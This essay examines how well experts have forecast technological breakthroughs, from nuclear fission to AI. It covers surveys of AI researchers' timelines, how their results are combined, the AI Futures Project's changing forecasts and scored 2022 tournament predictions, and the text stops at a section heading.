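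Szilard foresaw the chain reaction more clearly than almost anyone, yet he gave up on it in the same month as the discovery of nuclear fission, which made it possible. His case therefore supports the view that timing is hard to predict better than the view that a far-sighted outsider could have predicted it.

### Fermi's ten per cent

Early in 1939, Szilard wanted physicists to keep quiet about fission in case it led to a bomb. He asked his colleague Isidor Rabi to put this to Enrico Fermi, who answered "Nuts!" According to the online essay *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, Rabi asked Fermi what he meant, and Fermi said a chain reaction was a "remote possibility", which he put at 10%. Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if it meant they might die of it.

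In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) tells a stronger version, in which Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. The arithmetic is the same, but Fermi's estimate depended on whether splitting uranium released enough neutrons, which nobody had yet measured. The only source for the figure is Szilard, who was on the other side of the argument and recalled it on tapes he made decades later. Yudkowsky adds that a year later Fermi put atomic power fifty years off, but Yudkowsky says he has lost the source, so that remark shouldn't count for much.

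On 3 March 1939 Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons. Fermi also detected them in his own experiment and changed his mind. He started the first reactor in December 1942. His 10% estimate looks low in hindsight, but he stated it as a probability and tested it within weeks.

Szilard and Fermi were also too optimistic at one point. That spring they concluded that uranium and ordinary water would probably sustain a chain reaction, but a visiting physicist, George Placzek, showed them why this wouldn't work.

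### Failing to see what has already happened

Fission is also a case of the second failure, because physicists had been splitting uranium for years without knowing it. Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and seemed to produce new, heavier elements. Between 1935 and 1938, chemists tried to identify as many as 16 radioactive products. Known nuclear reactions only chipped small pieces off a nucleus, so physicists didn't expect a heavy one to break in half. When Otto Frisch explained fission to Niels Bohr in January 1939, Bohr exclaimed, "Oh, what fools we have been!"

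Once the right explanation was available, physicists accepted it very quickly. Luis Alvarez read about fission in a newspaper while having his hair cut in California, and rushed out to tell a student. His colleague Robert Oppenheimer first offered a proof that fission couldn't happen. A few hours later he saw the evidence on a screen. Within minutes he suggested that fission should release neutrons, and he was soon talking about power and bombs.

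Fission was unusually easy to check, since any well-equipped laboratory could repeat the experiment in a day. Many new ideas take much longer to catch on. Ke and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, looked for delayed recognition in the citation records of 22 million papers. They drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to those in its peak year, and measured how far the actual count fell below the line:

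B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

Here cₜ is the number of citations in year t, ℓₜ is the height of the line that year, and the sum runs from publication to the peak. Suppose a paper gets no citations in its first four years and 40 in its fifth. The line passes through 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, so B is 60. A paper whose citations grow by the same number each year along the line has a B of zero.

Ke and colleagues found that the delay before papers are heavily cited varies continuously, with no natural boundary between "sleeping" papers and ordinary ones. There are a few extreme cases, such as the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on quantum mechanics, which researchers began citing heavily only in the 1990s. But late citation doesn't always mean that experts missed something. Citations of a 1958 recipe for graphite oxide rose sharply after 2004 because physicists had isolated graphene and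 now had a use for the recipe.

*Bias Against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) tested whether original work takes longer to be recognised. It examined more than 660,000 papers from 2001 and counted a paper as novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had combined, with more credit for unlikely combinations. Only about 11% made any new combination. The most novel papers were less likely than ordinary ones to be among the top 1% by citations over roughly the first three years, but more likely over 15 years, and most of the extra citations came from outside their own field. They also tended to appear in less prestigious journals. New combinations of journals are a crude measure of originality, but a funder who judged these papers by their citations after three years would have undervalued many that later became important.

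Established experts may also discourage new approaches in their own field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compares the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar fields whose stars were alive. After a death, the star's collaborators published less in the field. Publications by people who had never worked with the star rose by about 8%, and these new papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. The comparison is fairly convincing evidence that the deaths caused the change. But the 8% rise is modest, which suggests that leading scientists slow new ideas somewhat without keeping them out.

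All three studies measure how quickly scientists take up published work, so they provide little evidence about whether anyone could have predicted it. They still matter for forecasts, because a forecaster who misreads or ignores the latest results will misjudge how much progress is still needed.

### The "no fire alarm" argument

Yudkowsky used the flight and fission cases to argue that there will be no agreed signal before human-level AI arrives. He was answering people who wanted to wait for clearer signs before working on AI safety.

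Yudkowsky starts with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, who let smoke drift into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. When a student sat with two actors who ignored it, the rate fell to 10%. Yudkowsky thinks these students were afraid of looking foolish. In his view, a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

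He then gives several reasons why AI won't have an equivalent:

- A technology feels equally distant to people who don't know how to build it, whether it is fifty years away or two.
- The most advanced project determines when a breakthrough happens. Most experts aren't part of that project and don't know what it knows.
- Researchers judge difficulty by today's tools. By Yudkowsky's estimate, one student in 2017 could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier.
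- Any milestone is open to dispute. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people could reasonably conclude that chess was easier than they had thought.

He also describes a conference panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that human-level AI was very far off. He asked for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other named scores of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Scores were then between 50 and 60%, and a few months later a new system reached about 70%. The Winograd prediction still held when he wrote, but he took the silence to mean that the panel's confidence about the distant future didn't come from any model of progress.

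Part of his argument has held up well. The explainer *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists milestones that people once proposed as signs that human-level AI was close, including winning at chess and Go, passing a Turing test, making art and driving cars. AI has now reached all of them, and none produced general agreement that human-level AI was about to arrive.

### Replies

One reader replied to Yudkowsky that being surprised by a breakthrough doesn't mean your forecast was unreasonable. If you roll a 20-sided die until it shows a 1, you should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the last one. Similarly, if flight had a 2% chance of arriving each year, the average wait would be fifty years, but there would still be a 4% chance of it arriving within two. Wilbur Wright's remark could therefore have been a sound estimate followed by an unlikely outcome. This reply makes the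 experts look less foolish, but it also supports Yudkowsky's claim that there may be no warning before a breakthrough.

Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, replied in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021). She doubts that people need an alarm to act, since they respond to many dangers, such as climate change, as evidence builds up and the first people to worry persuade others. She also questions whether embarrassment explains why students stayed put in the smoke experiment. They may have taken the others' calm as evidence that there was no fire. If so, better evidence and open discussion could get people to act long before everyone agrees. Another reader pointed out that people leave when an alarm sounds partly because their schools drilled them to, so a group could agree in advance on what it would do if AI passed a particular test.

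The fission case supports Grace more than Yudkowsky's account suggests. Newspapers covered fission more than six years before Hiroshima, though he writes that most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the headlines about the bombing. Fission was on the front page of a Washington newspaper in January 1939, and that spring *The New York Times* described an explosion that could wipe out the city. On 22 April a French team reported in *Nature* that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons. Within a week, a British minister had asked officials to secure Belgian uranium and a German ministry had held a conference on the subject.

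These governments acted without any consensus. Bohr thought that April that a bomb would take "the entire efforts of a country" and was therefore out of the question. Britain's chief scientific adviser didn't believe anyone could make one. British work nearly stopped until Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated in 1940 that a bomb would need a few kilograms of the right kind of uranium rather than tons. A published measurement was enough to make several governments take the possibility seriously, even though there was no fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense.

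### The breakthroughs that didn't come

People remember all of these cases because the experts were wrong, so they are a biased sample. Suppose experts correctly give each of a hundred technologies a 2% chance of arriving each year. They will expect each to take about fifty years on average, but about four will arrive within two years. People will quote the forecasts for those four as mistakes and ignore the forecasts for the other 96.

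Physicists' views on atomic energy before 1939 show how much the anecdotes leave out. Badash and colleagues collected four decades of them, including these:

| Year | Who | View of atomic energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1922 | Vladimir Vernadsky | Inevitable, perhaps soon, perhaps after a century |
| 1922 | Francis Aston | Optimistic that people would release and control it |
| 1924 | J. B. S. Haldane | Would come, but after travel to the Moon |
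| 1933 | Ernest Rutherford | "Moonshine" with present means |
| 1934 | Albert Einstein | Attempts to release it were fruitless |
| 1934 | Lev Landau | Possible if a neutron reaction released more neutrons |
| 1935 | Frédéric Joliot-Curie | Scientists would learn to make explosive chain reactions |
| 1936 | Niels Bohr | More remote the more physicists learned |

Experts were clearly divided over whether nuclear energy could be put to use. Rutherford, Einstein and Bohr were sceptical, while Landau and Joliot-Curie were optimistic. Quoting only one side can make experts look either blind or far-sighted. Few of them gave a date, so we can't score the group's accuracy. Some of the enthusiasm was also much too early. In 1903 the press claimed that an ounce of radium could drive a car around the world.

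Fusion power is a well-known case of experts expecting a breakthrough too soon. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, chairing a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control fusion within twenty years. More than seventy years later, no fusion plant supplies electricity to the grid. Fusion researchers can fairly say that their forecasts depended on funding, but anyone who forecasts a date has to predict the funding too. A US government plan from 1976 projected that a demonstration plant would be running by about 1990 with the most generous funding and never with the least, and actual funding was close to the lowest level.

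Early AI researchers, by contrast, were too optimistic, and Mullins found that forecasts of events that did happen were too early about as often as they were too late. The flight and fission cases therefore show that forecasts of "fifty years away" can be badly wrong, but not that they usually are, or that wrong forecasts are usually too late.

### How often trends jump

In *Discontinuous Progress in History* (2020), Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts studied how common sudden breakthroughs are. They searched 38 technological trends, such as the height of buildings and the range of guns, for single advances worth at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

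Ten events produced a clear jump of more than a hundred years in at least one trend. They included the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and a 1987 material that superconducts at unusually high temperatures. Another 53 events produced smaller or less certain jumps. On average, each trend had about 0.001 large jumps a year, and 0.02 jumps of any size. If jumps are independent from year to year, a given trend has about a 2.5% chance of a large jump over 25 years, and about a 40% chance of a jump of any size.

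These estimates are probably too high for a typical technology. AI Impacts looked for trends that people had suggested might contain jumps, so its collection has more jumps than a random sample would.

A jump is also different from a surprise. The George Washington Bridge of 1931 was one of the ten large jumps because its span was far longer than any before it, but engineers had spent years building it in public view. Battery prices fell fairly steadily and still surprised the experts. The Wrights' first flight isn't among the ten, since their machine was slower than a train and flew less than 300 metres. Aircraft appear on the list only 16 years later, in 1919, when the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic beat the fastest ships. Until then, someone watching only the speed of ocean crossings would have seen nothing unusual.

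## When AI researchers expect human-level AI

Some forecasts of human-level AI have already proved wrong. In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Few people knew the field better, but in 1985 machines still couldn't do this. He had also been too optimistic in 1958, when he and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took nearly forty years for a computer to beat the human champion.

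People remember Simon because he was wrong, so his case has the same bias as the stories about flight. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined a collection of 257 published predictions about AI and found 95 that gave a usable date for human-level AI. Over a third of those put it 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. A cynical explanation is that forecasters may choose dates soon enough to attract attention but late enough that they will have retired. The pattern could also come from forecasters who think AI has the same chance of arriving every year, since they should always expect the same wait, like the person rolling a 20-sided die.

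Armstrong and Sotala also reported, because of a spreadsheet mistake, that experts and amateurs gave much the same dates, which would suggest that knowing about AI doesn't help. Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out the mistake in 2016, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. When AI Impacts sorted the forecasters again, those working on general-purpose AI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did. They may have known something the others didn't, or they may have chosen the work because they already expected it to succeed.

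Collections of published predictions also leave out most researchers, because people rarely publish that they have no idea when AI will arrive, but surveys can at least include them.

### Four surveys

Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. The median answer was a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by some time between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Müller and Bostrom defined this as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

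AI Impacts has used a more demanding definition in its surveys, which began in 2016. It asks researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It tells them to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, to consider what is feasible whether or not anyone adopts it, and to assume that nothing seriously disrupts science in the meantime.

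The latest survey is from December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 2024 figures below come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The last two columns give the year by which the combined forecast reached a 50% probability.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Every task | Every occupation |
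|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

*What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (AI Impacts, 2022), the first write-up of the 2022 survey, gives 2059 as the date when researchers expected AI to be able to do every task. A later paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), gives the 2022 survey's date as 2060. In the 2024 survey, 2,052 people replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

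Researchers' expected wait for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. Eight years of that 27-year drop are the time that passed between the two dates. The other 19 came from the expected date moving earlier, mostly between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. In 2023, AI Impacts also began inviting authors from six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that the new groups held similar opinions to the old ones, so researchers as a group did change their expectations.

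The 18-year wait falls within the 15-to-25-year range that Armstrong and Sotala considered suspicious. But respondents in 2016 had said 45 years, so a habit of always saying "about twenty years" can't explain the drop to 18. Experts also haven't moved steadily towards earlier dates since polling began. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave dates in the 2040s before AI Impacts ran its first survey, though for an easier milestone.

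A single year also doesn't show how uncertain the forecast is. The combined 2023 forecast gave machines a 10% chance of doing every task by 2027 and an 80% chance by about 2110.

### Every task, but not every job

In a different question, AI Impacts asked some of the respondents when every occupation would become fully automatable, meaning that machines could do it better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet in 2023 the combined answer was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The gap has been at least 56 years in every survey.

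Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the forecasts for tasks and occupations differ. Only the question about tasks told people to assume no major disruption to science, so people answering about occupations may have allowed for wars and other disasters. That could explain the whole gap only if they were very pessimistic. The combined forecast gives tasks roughly an 80% chance by the 2110s. To bring that down to 50%, respondents would have to see nearly a 40% chance of a disaster that stopped automation for good.

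The order of the questions seems a likelier cause. Before asking about all occupations, AI Impacts asked about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. It then asked people to name one of the last occupations that would become automatable and estimate when that would happen. Someone who has just thought about automating the work of a priest or a kindergarten teacher will probably give a later date than someone thinking about "tasks" in general. This would explain the direction of the gap, but nobody has shown that it explains the size.

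If the order is the cause, it is unclear which date to believe. Thinking about particular jobs may remind people of real obstacles they overlook when they hear the word "task". It may also make them focus on one difficult job and forget how much better AI could be by then. For someone using the survey to plan a career, the choice between these explanations matters more than all the developments in AI between 2016 and 2024.

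### Asking for a year or a probability

AI Impacts also varied the form of the question. It asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asked the other half for the chance within a fixed number of years, such as 10, 20 and 40. A person with a settled view should give consistent answers to both, but the two halves of the sample did not. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the median answers from 2023:

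| Milestone | When asked for a year | When asked for a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 50% within 20 years | 30% within 20 years, 50% within 40 |
| Every occupation | 50% within 70 years | 2% within 20 years, 10% within 50 |

Grace and colleagues' combined answers for tasks gave a wait of 17 years among people asked to name years and 34 among people asked to give probabilities. The published wait of 24 years is a compromise between the two. AI Impacts assigned the two forms of the question at random, so differences between the people can't explain much of the gap. Many respondents probably had no date in mind until someone asked for one. The median answers are also suspiciously round. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports 2016 medians of 50, 100 and 200 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of automating all labour.

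Grace and colleagues also estimated the timing indirectly, by asking researchers how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it, and assuming that progress would continue at the same speed. For example, if an area has covered a third of the distance in ten years, it needs another twenty. The median result was 19 years, which is fairly close to the 24 years for tasks but far from the 93 years for occupations. This gives some support to the earlier date, although each researcher judged only one area, and machines won't be able to do everything until the last area reaches human level.

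In 2016, 2022 and 2023, respondents with first degrees from Asia expected machines to be able to do every task significantly sooner than those with first degrees from North America did. Both groups published at the same conferences, so the gap is hard to attribute to a difference in technical knowledge.

### How hundreds of answers become one year

Each person in the survey gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, showing how that person's probability rises over time. They then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year and reported 2047, the year in which the average crossed 50%.

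They used a gamma distribution, a curve with two adjustable numbers, which can't always pass through three points. Adamczewski found that when it didn't fit, it often matched two points and missed the third. One person thought there was a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. This badly misrepresents that person's view, but the combined forecast hardly changed when Adamczewski used curves that matched every point.

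The choice between mean and median makes much more difference. Suppose three experts give chances of 2%, 10% and 90% that human-level AI will arrive by 2050. The mean is 34%, because one confident expert pulls it up, while the median is 10%. If they give 20%, 90% and 100% for 2090, one doubter pulls the mean down to 70%, while the median is 90%. The median curve starts lower and ends higher, so it suggests more certainty about when human-level AI will arrive. Adamczewski found this pattern in every question he plotted.

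Averaging the years themselves would be worse. When AI Impacts asked how long it would take to reach a 50% chance of automating all occupations, the mean answer was about 784,000 years, because a few people gave enormous numbers.

Adamczewski's preferred version takes the median and also combines the questions about tasks and occupations. His figures for the 2023 survey are:

| What is forecast | How the answers are combined | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
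|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The same survey can therefore produce a headline date of 2047, 2073 or 2110. Grace and colleagues' own figure for occupations is 2116. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that combining the questions is an improvement, and very low confidence that the median is. He most strongly recommends showing how much the experts disagree. The middle half of them gave chances of full automation by 2048 ranging from 1% to 60%.

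There is good reason to prefer the mean here, because experts' ranges are usually too narrow and averaging their probabilities keeps their disagreement in the result, as in the earlier example of two price forecasts. The median discards much of that disagreement. The 20% and 80% points are 55 years apart in Adamczewski's combined version, compared with 79 in the original forecast about tasks, although no new information justifies the narrower range.

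Experts disagree too much for any average of their forecasts to represent a consensus. When Adamczewski looked at the chance they gave of automating every occupation by 2080 or 2100, he found one large group near zero and another near 100%. Hardly anyone in either group would agree with a date halfway between the two groups' forecasts.

### The researchers who didn't answer

Most of the people AI Impacts invites don't reply, and the share who do has fallen with each survey. If nonrespondents expect human-level AI at different times from respondents, the results will be off by an unknown amount. In 2024, nine in ten didn't reply. If their median forecast were 2060, the median for everyone invited would be close to 2060 whatever the respondents said.

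One reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI's risks were less likely to open the survey. People who expect powerful AI soon may also be more interested in the survey, which would make its dates too early. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the concern that AI researchers may be unusually optimistic about their field. In that case, the dates would be too early even if everyone answered.

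In 2023 AI Impacts ran a pilot in which it offered payment to about a thousand people and none to another thousand, and then decided to offer everyone $50, which should have attracted some people with little interest in the subject. Grace and colleagues also compared those who replied with those who didn't, and found that most groups took part at similar rates. Among the exceptions, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), were researchers with more than 1,000 citations, who were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person invited. This comparison can reveal a shortage of senior researchers, but not of people with a particular opinion about AI, because nobody knows the opinions of those who didn't reply.

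Portfolio reports that AI Impacts' sample is likely to under-represent staff at the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to survey. This probably makes the dates too late, since the heads of those companies expect much faster progress than most experts do, and their researchers may as well. People at these companies know about systems that nobody outside has seen, but they also have money and reputations at stake.

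The 2024 answers were also 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, so they show what researchers thought before the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026.

### A panel in spring 2026

More recent forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock helped to found. It regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes, it asked about an AI system on sale to customers that meets two conditions:

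- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

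Experts give human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, assuming it arrives this century. They put the chance of that at 80%, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may not come from the same person.

The panel's dates are later than AI Impacts' 2042, even though the panel's definition is easier to meet. That definition excludes physical work, requires the AI to do only 90% of the tasks, and allows it to cost more than a human. But the panel includes economists and others who aren't AI researchers, and its members had to predict a majority vote as well as the technology. Those differences evidently affected the dates more than the easier definition did.

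Researchers gave very different answers when asked about a still looser definition. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers about AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report on the poll, 22.3% thought such AI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five. Yet 52.4% also thought that reaching it would take a fundamental discovery. The sample is small, but these researchers disagreed about whether such AI already existed as well as when it would arrive.

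### From 2027 to 2030 and back

A survey produces one date every year or two, from different people each time. The AI Futures Project, a small American research group, has published a much more detailed record of how its own members changed their minds. The group became famous in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over the work of improving AI and soon far exceeds human abilities. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, was the lead author, and his colleague Eli Lifland contributed.

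The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists two forecasters' median dates for when AI will be able to match the best human experts at almost any kind of mental work. The April 2026 figures come from the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved both medians earlier by about a year and a half.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
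|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's 2018 figure is a rough guess from a forecast he made at the time, a 30% chance by 2040.

Some commentators in November 2025 and several newspapers in early 2026 reported that the group had postponed its prediction. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, wrote that human-level AI was not coming in 2027 and that the forecast had never been based on a sound analysis. The group replied that it had never been confident about 2027. That was the most likely year in its forecast, and the most likely year is usually earlier than the median when the possible dates stretch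 far into the future. Critics had compared the old most likely year with a new median. Kokotajlo's median had moved by less than three years since publication, and Lifland's by about four.

Still, the critics had a point. A scenario called *AI 2027* was bound to leave readers with that year in mind, and even its lead author's median forecast was 2028 by the time it came out.

Progress in AI programming during early 2026 then led both men to move their dates earlier. In August, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the dates hardly changed, but the group felt "somewhat more confident". Kokotajlo had used three methods to estimate when AI would take over programming, based on the length of task AI could complete, how much it sped up programmers, and company revenue. All three gave nearly the same answer.

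By November the group had changed its mind again. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI's help alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% even in their most aggressive forecast.

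All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By this they mean AI that a company would choose over the best human research team in the world if it could keep only one. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

### How much the November forecast rests on

Lifland and colleagues used several methods. Some extended a recent trend, such as the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles, until it reached full automation. These mostly gave dates in the second half of 2027, with one giving mid-2028. The group also ran its full model many times with different assumptions and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate. In those runs, the median arrival date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027.

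Selecting runs this way is a standard method, and it works well if the model is basically sound. But the observation was very unlikely under the model, so either something unlikely happened or the model was wrong in a way that could also affect the remaining runs. The group considers several explanations for the model's error but says it couldn't reach strong conclusions.

The methods are also less independent than a list of them suggests, since nearly all depend on what is happening inside one company. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company withheld the most important evidence from the published report, saying it was proprietary. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI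 and Google usage data that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than such forecasts assume. He used little if any data from Anthropic, because it hadn't released anything as detailed. So the most alarming and the most reassuring evidence come from different companies, and outsiders can't easily compare them.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the group moved in the right direction but too far. He thinks the chance of the superhuman researcher arriving in 2027 is somewhat under 50%.

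### What the swings show

Forecasters should revise their dates when they learn something new, but others shouldn't be able to predict the revisions. If Lifland had known in 2022 that his date would be earlier in 2024, he should have moved it straight away. His median fell five times in a row, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, and the survey dates for tasks have also moved earlier every time. These runs are more striking because each year that passes without human-level AI should, on its own, push the expected date later. They suggest that these forecasters reacted too slowly to progress in AI. Mowshowitz similarly describes many of the latest changes as people "fixing their failure to update previously".

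But Lifland then moved his forecast later, to 2033 and then 2035, before moving it earlier again. Someone who had extended his trend in mid-2025 would have been wrong about his next two revisions.

The size of the swings is informative as well. For a yes-or-no question, a consistent forecaster who starts at probability p should expect the squares of all later changes to add up to

p(1 − p)

by the time the question is settled. Suppose someone gives human-level AI by 2028 a 40% chance, drops to 10%, then rises to 50%. The expected total is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The two changes already add up to 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25, and at 50% the forecaster should expect another 0.25 before the answer is known. One such case could be bad luck, but a group that did this on many questions would be overreacting to news.

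Kokotajlo's 2025 revisions pass this sort of check fairly easily, because he had always said his uncertainty was large, and a shift of two or three years is small by comparison. His revision in autumn 2026 is harder to excuse. In August he had treated the agreement between three methods as a reason for more confidence. But he had guessed the inputs to all three himself, so their agreement was weak evidence, and a footnote to the update acknowledges that the authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The forecast changed substantially within three months.

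Some of the listed reasons for changes have little to do with new evidence about AI. Lifland gives "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines" as at least part of the reason he moved from 2038 to 2035, and says he has forgotten the rest. A commenter on a forum copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* placed their views between Lifland's and Kokotajlo's, then checked the numbers and found their views were close to Lifland's. They added that their views "aren't that stable on reflection". These forecasters deserve credit for saying so in public, since most people who give a date for human-level AI leave no record of their previous one.

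The group also changed its question. Until August 2026, some members forecast what would actually happen, while others assumed that nobody would hold development back. They then agreed that everyone would make that assumption, which makes the newer dates somewhat earlier than the older ones would have been on the same evidence.

The forecasts of the spring panel and the AI Futures Project are now so far apart that the next year should help to show which is closer. The panel's median answers imply only a 20% chance by 2039, so its chance for the end of 2027 must be small, perhaps 3%. If the AI Futures Project's figure for that date is 50%, the AI's arrival by then would favour the group over the panel by about 17 to 1, while its failure to arrive would favour the panel by only about 2 to 1. The group's forecast is conditional on companies and governments not deliberately slowing development,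 so it can't be scored if they do so in the meantime.

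## Forecasts of AI progress that can already be scored

Nobody can score a forecast of human-level AI yet, but the dates for many narrower AI forecasts have passed. Most of these were made only one to four years ahead, so they aren't long-range forecasts. They do show whether the groups behind the AI timelines have so far predicted slower or faster progress than actually happened.

### The 2022 tournament

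In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered questions about threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that encouraged participants to forecast accurately and to write reasons that would help others do so. Participants made their last changes on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

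By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had put on four AI outcomes that went on to happen:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (school competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
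| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A low probability on a test score isn't always a mistake, because a forecaster who considers many scores possible will give each one a low probability. But AI scored well above expectations on all three tests. The olympiad question was about when AI would win gold, and AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

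Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen from renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual price was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the superforecasters' median was 0.32 million tonnes a year and the experts' was 0.60 million, while the actual figure was 0.01 million. The domain experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

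Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them around the 3rd percentile of participants. But individual experts and superforecasters were less accurate than two simple rules, "nothing changes" and "the trend continues". The institute attributes this partly to the questions, since many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but there was no sign that even the median was more accurate than trend extrapolation.

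Those are averages across every subject. On the AI questions, a forecast of no change would have done very badly, since it would have meant no gold medal and no improvement in test scores.

### From "just right" to far too slow

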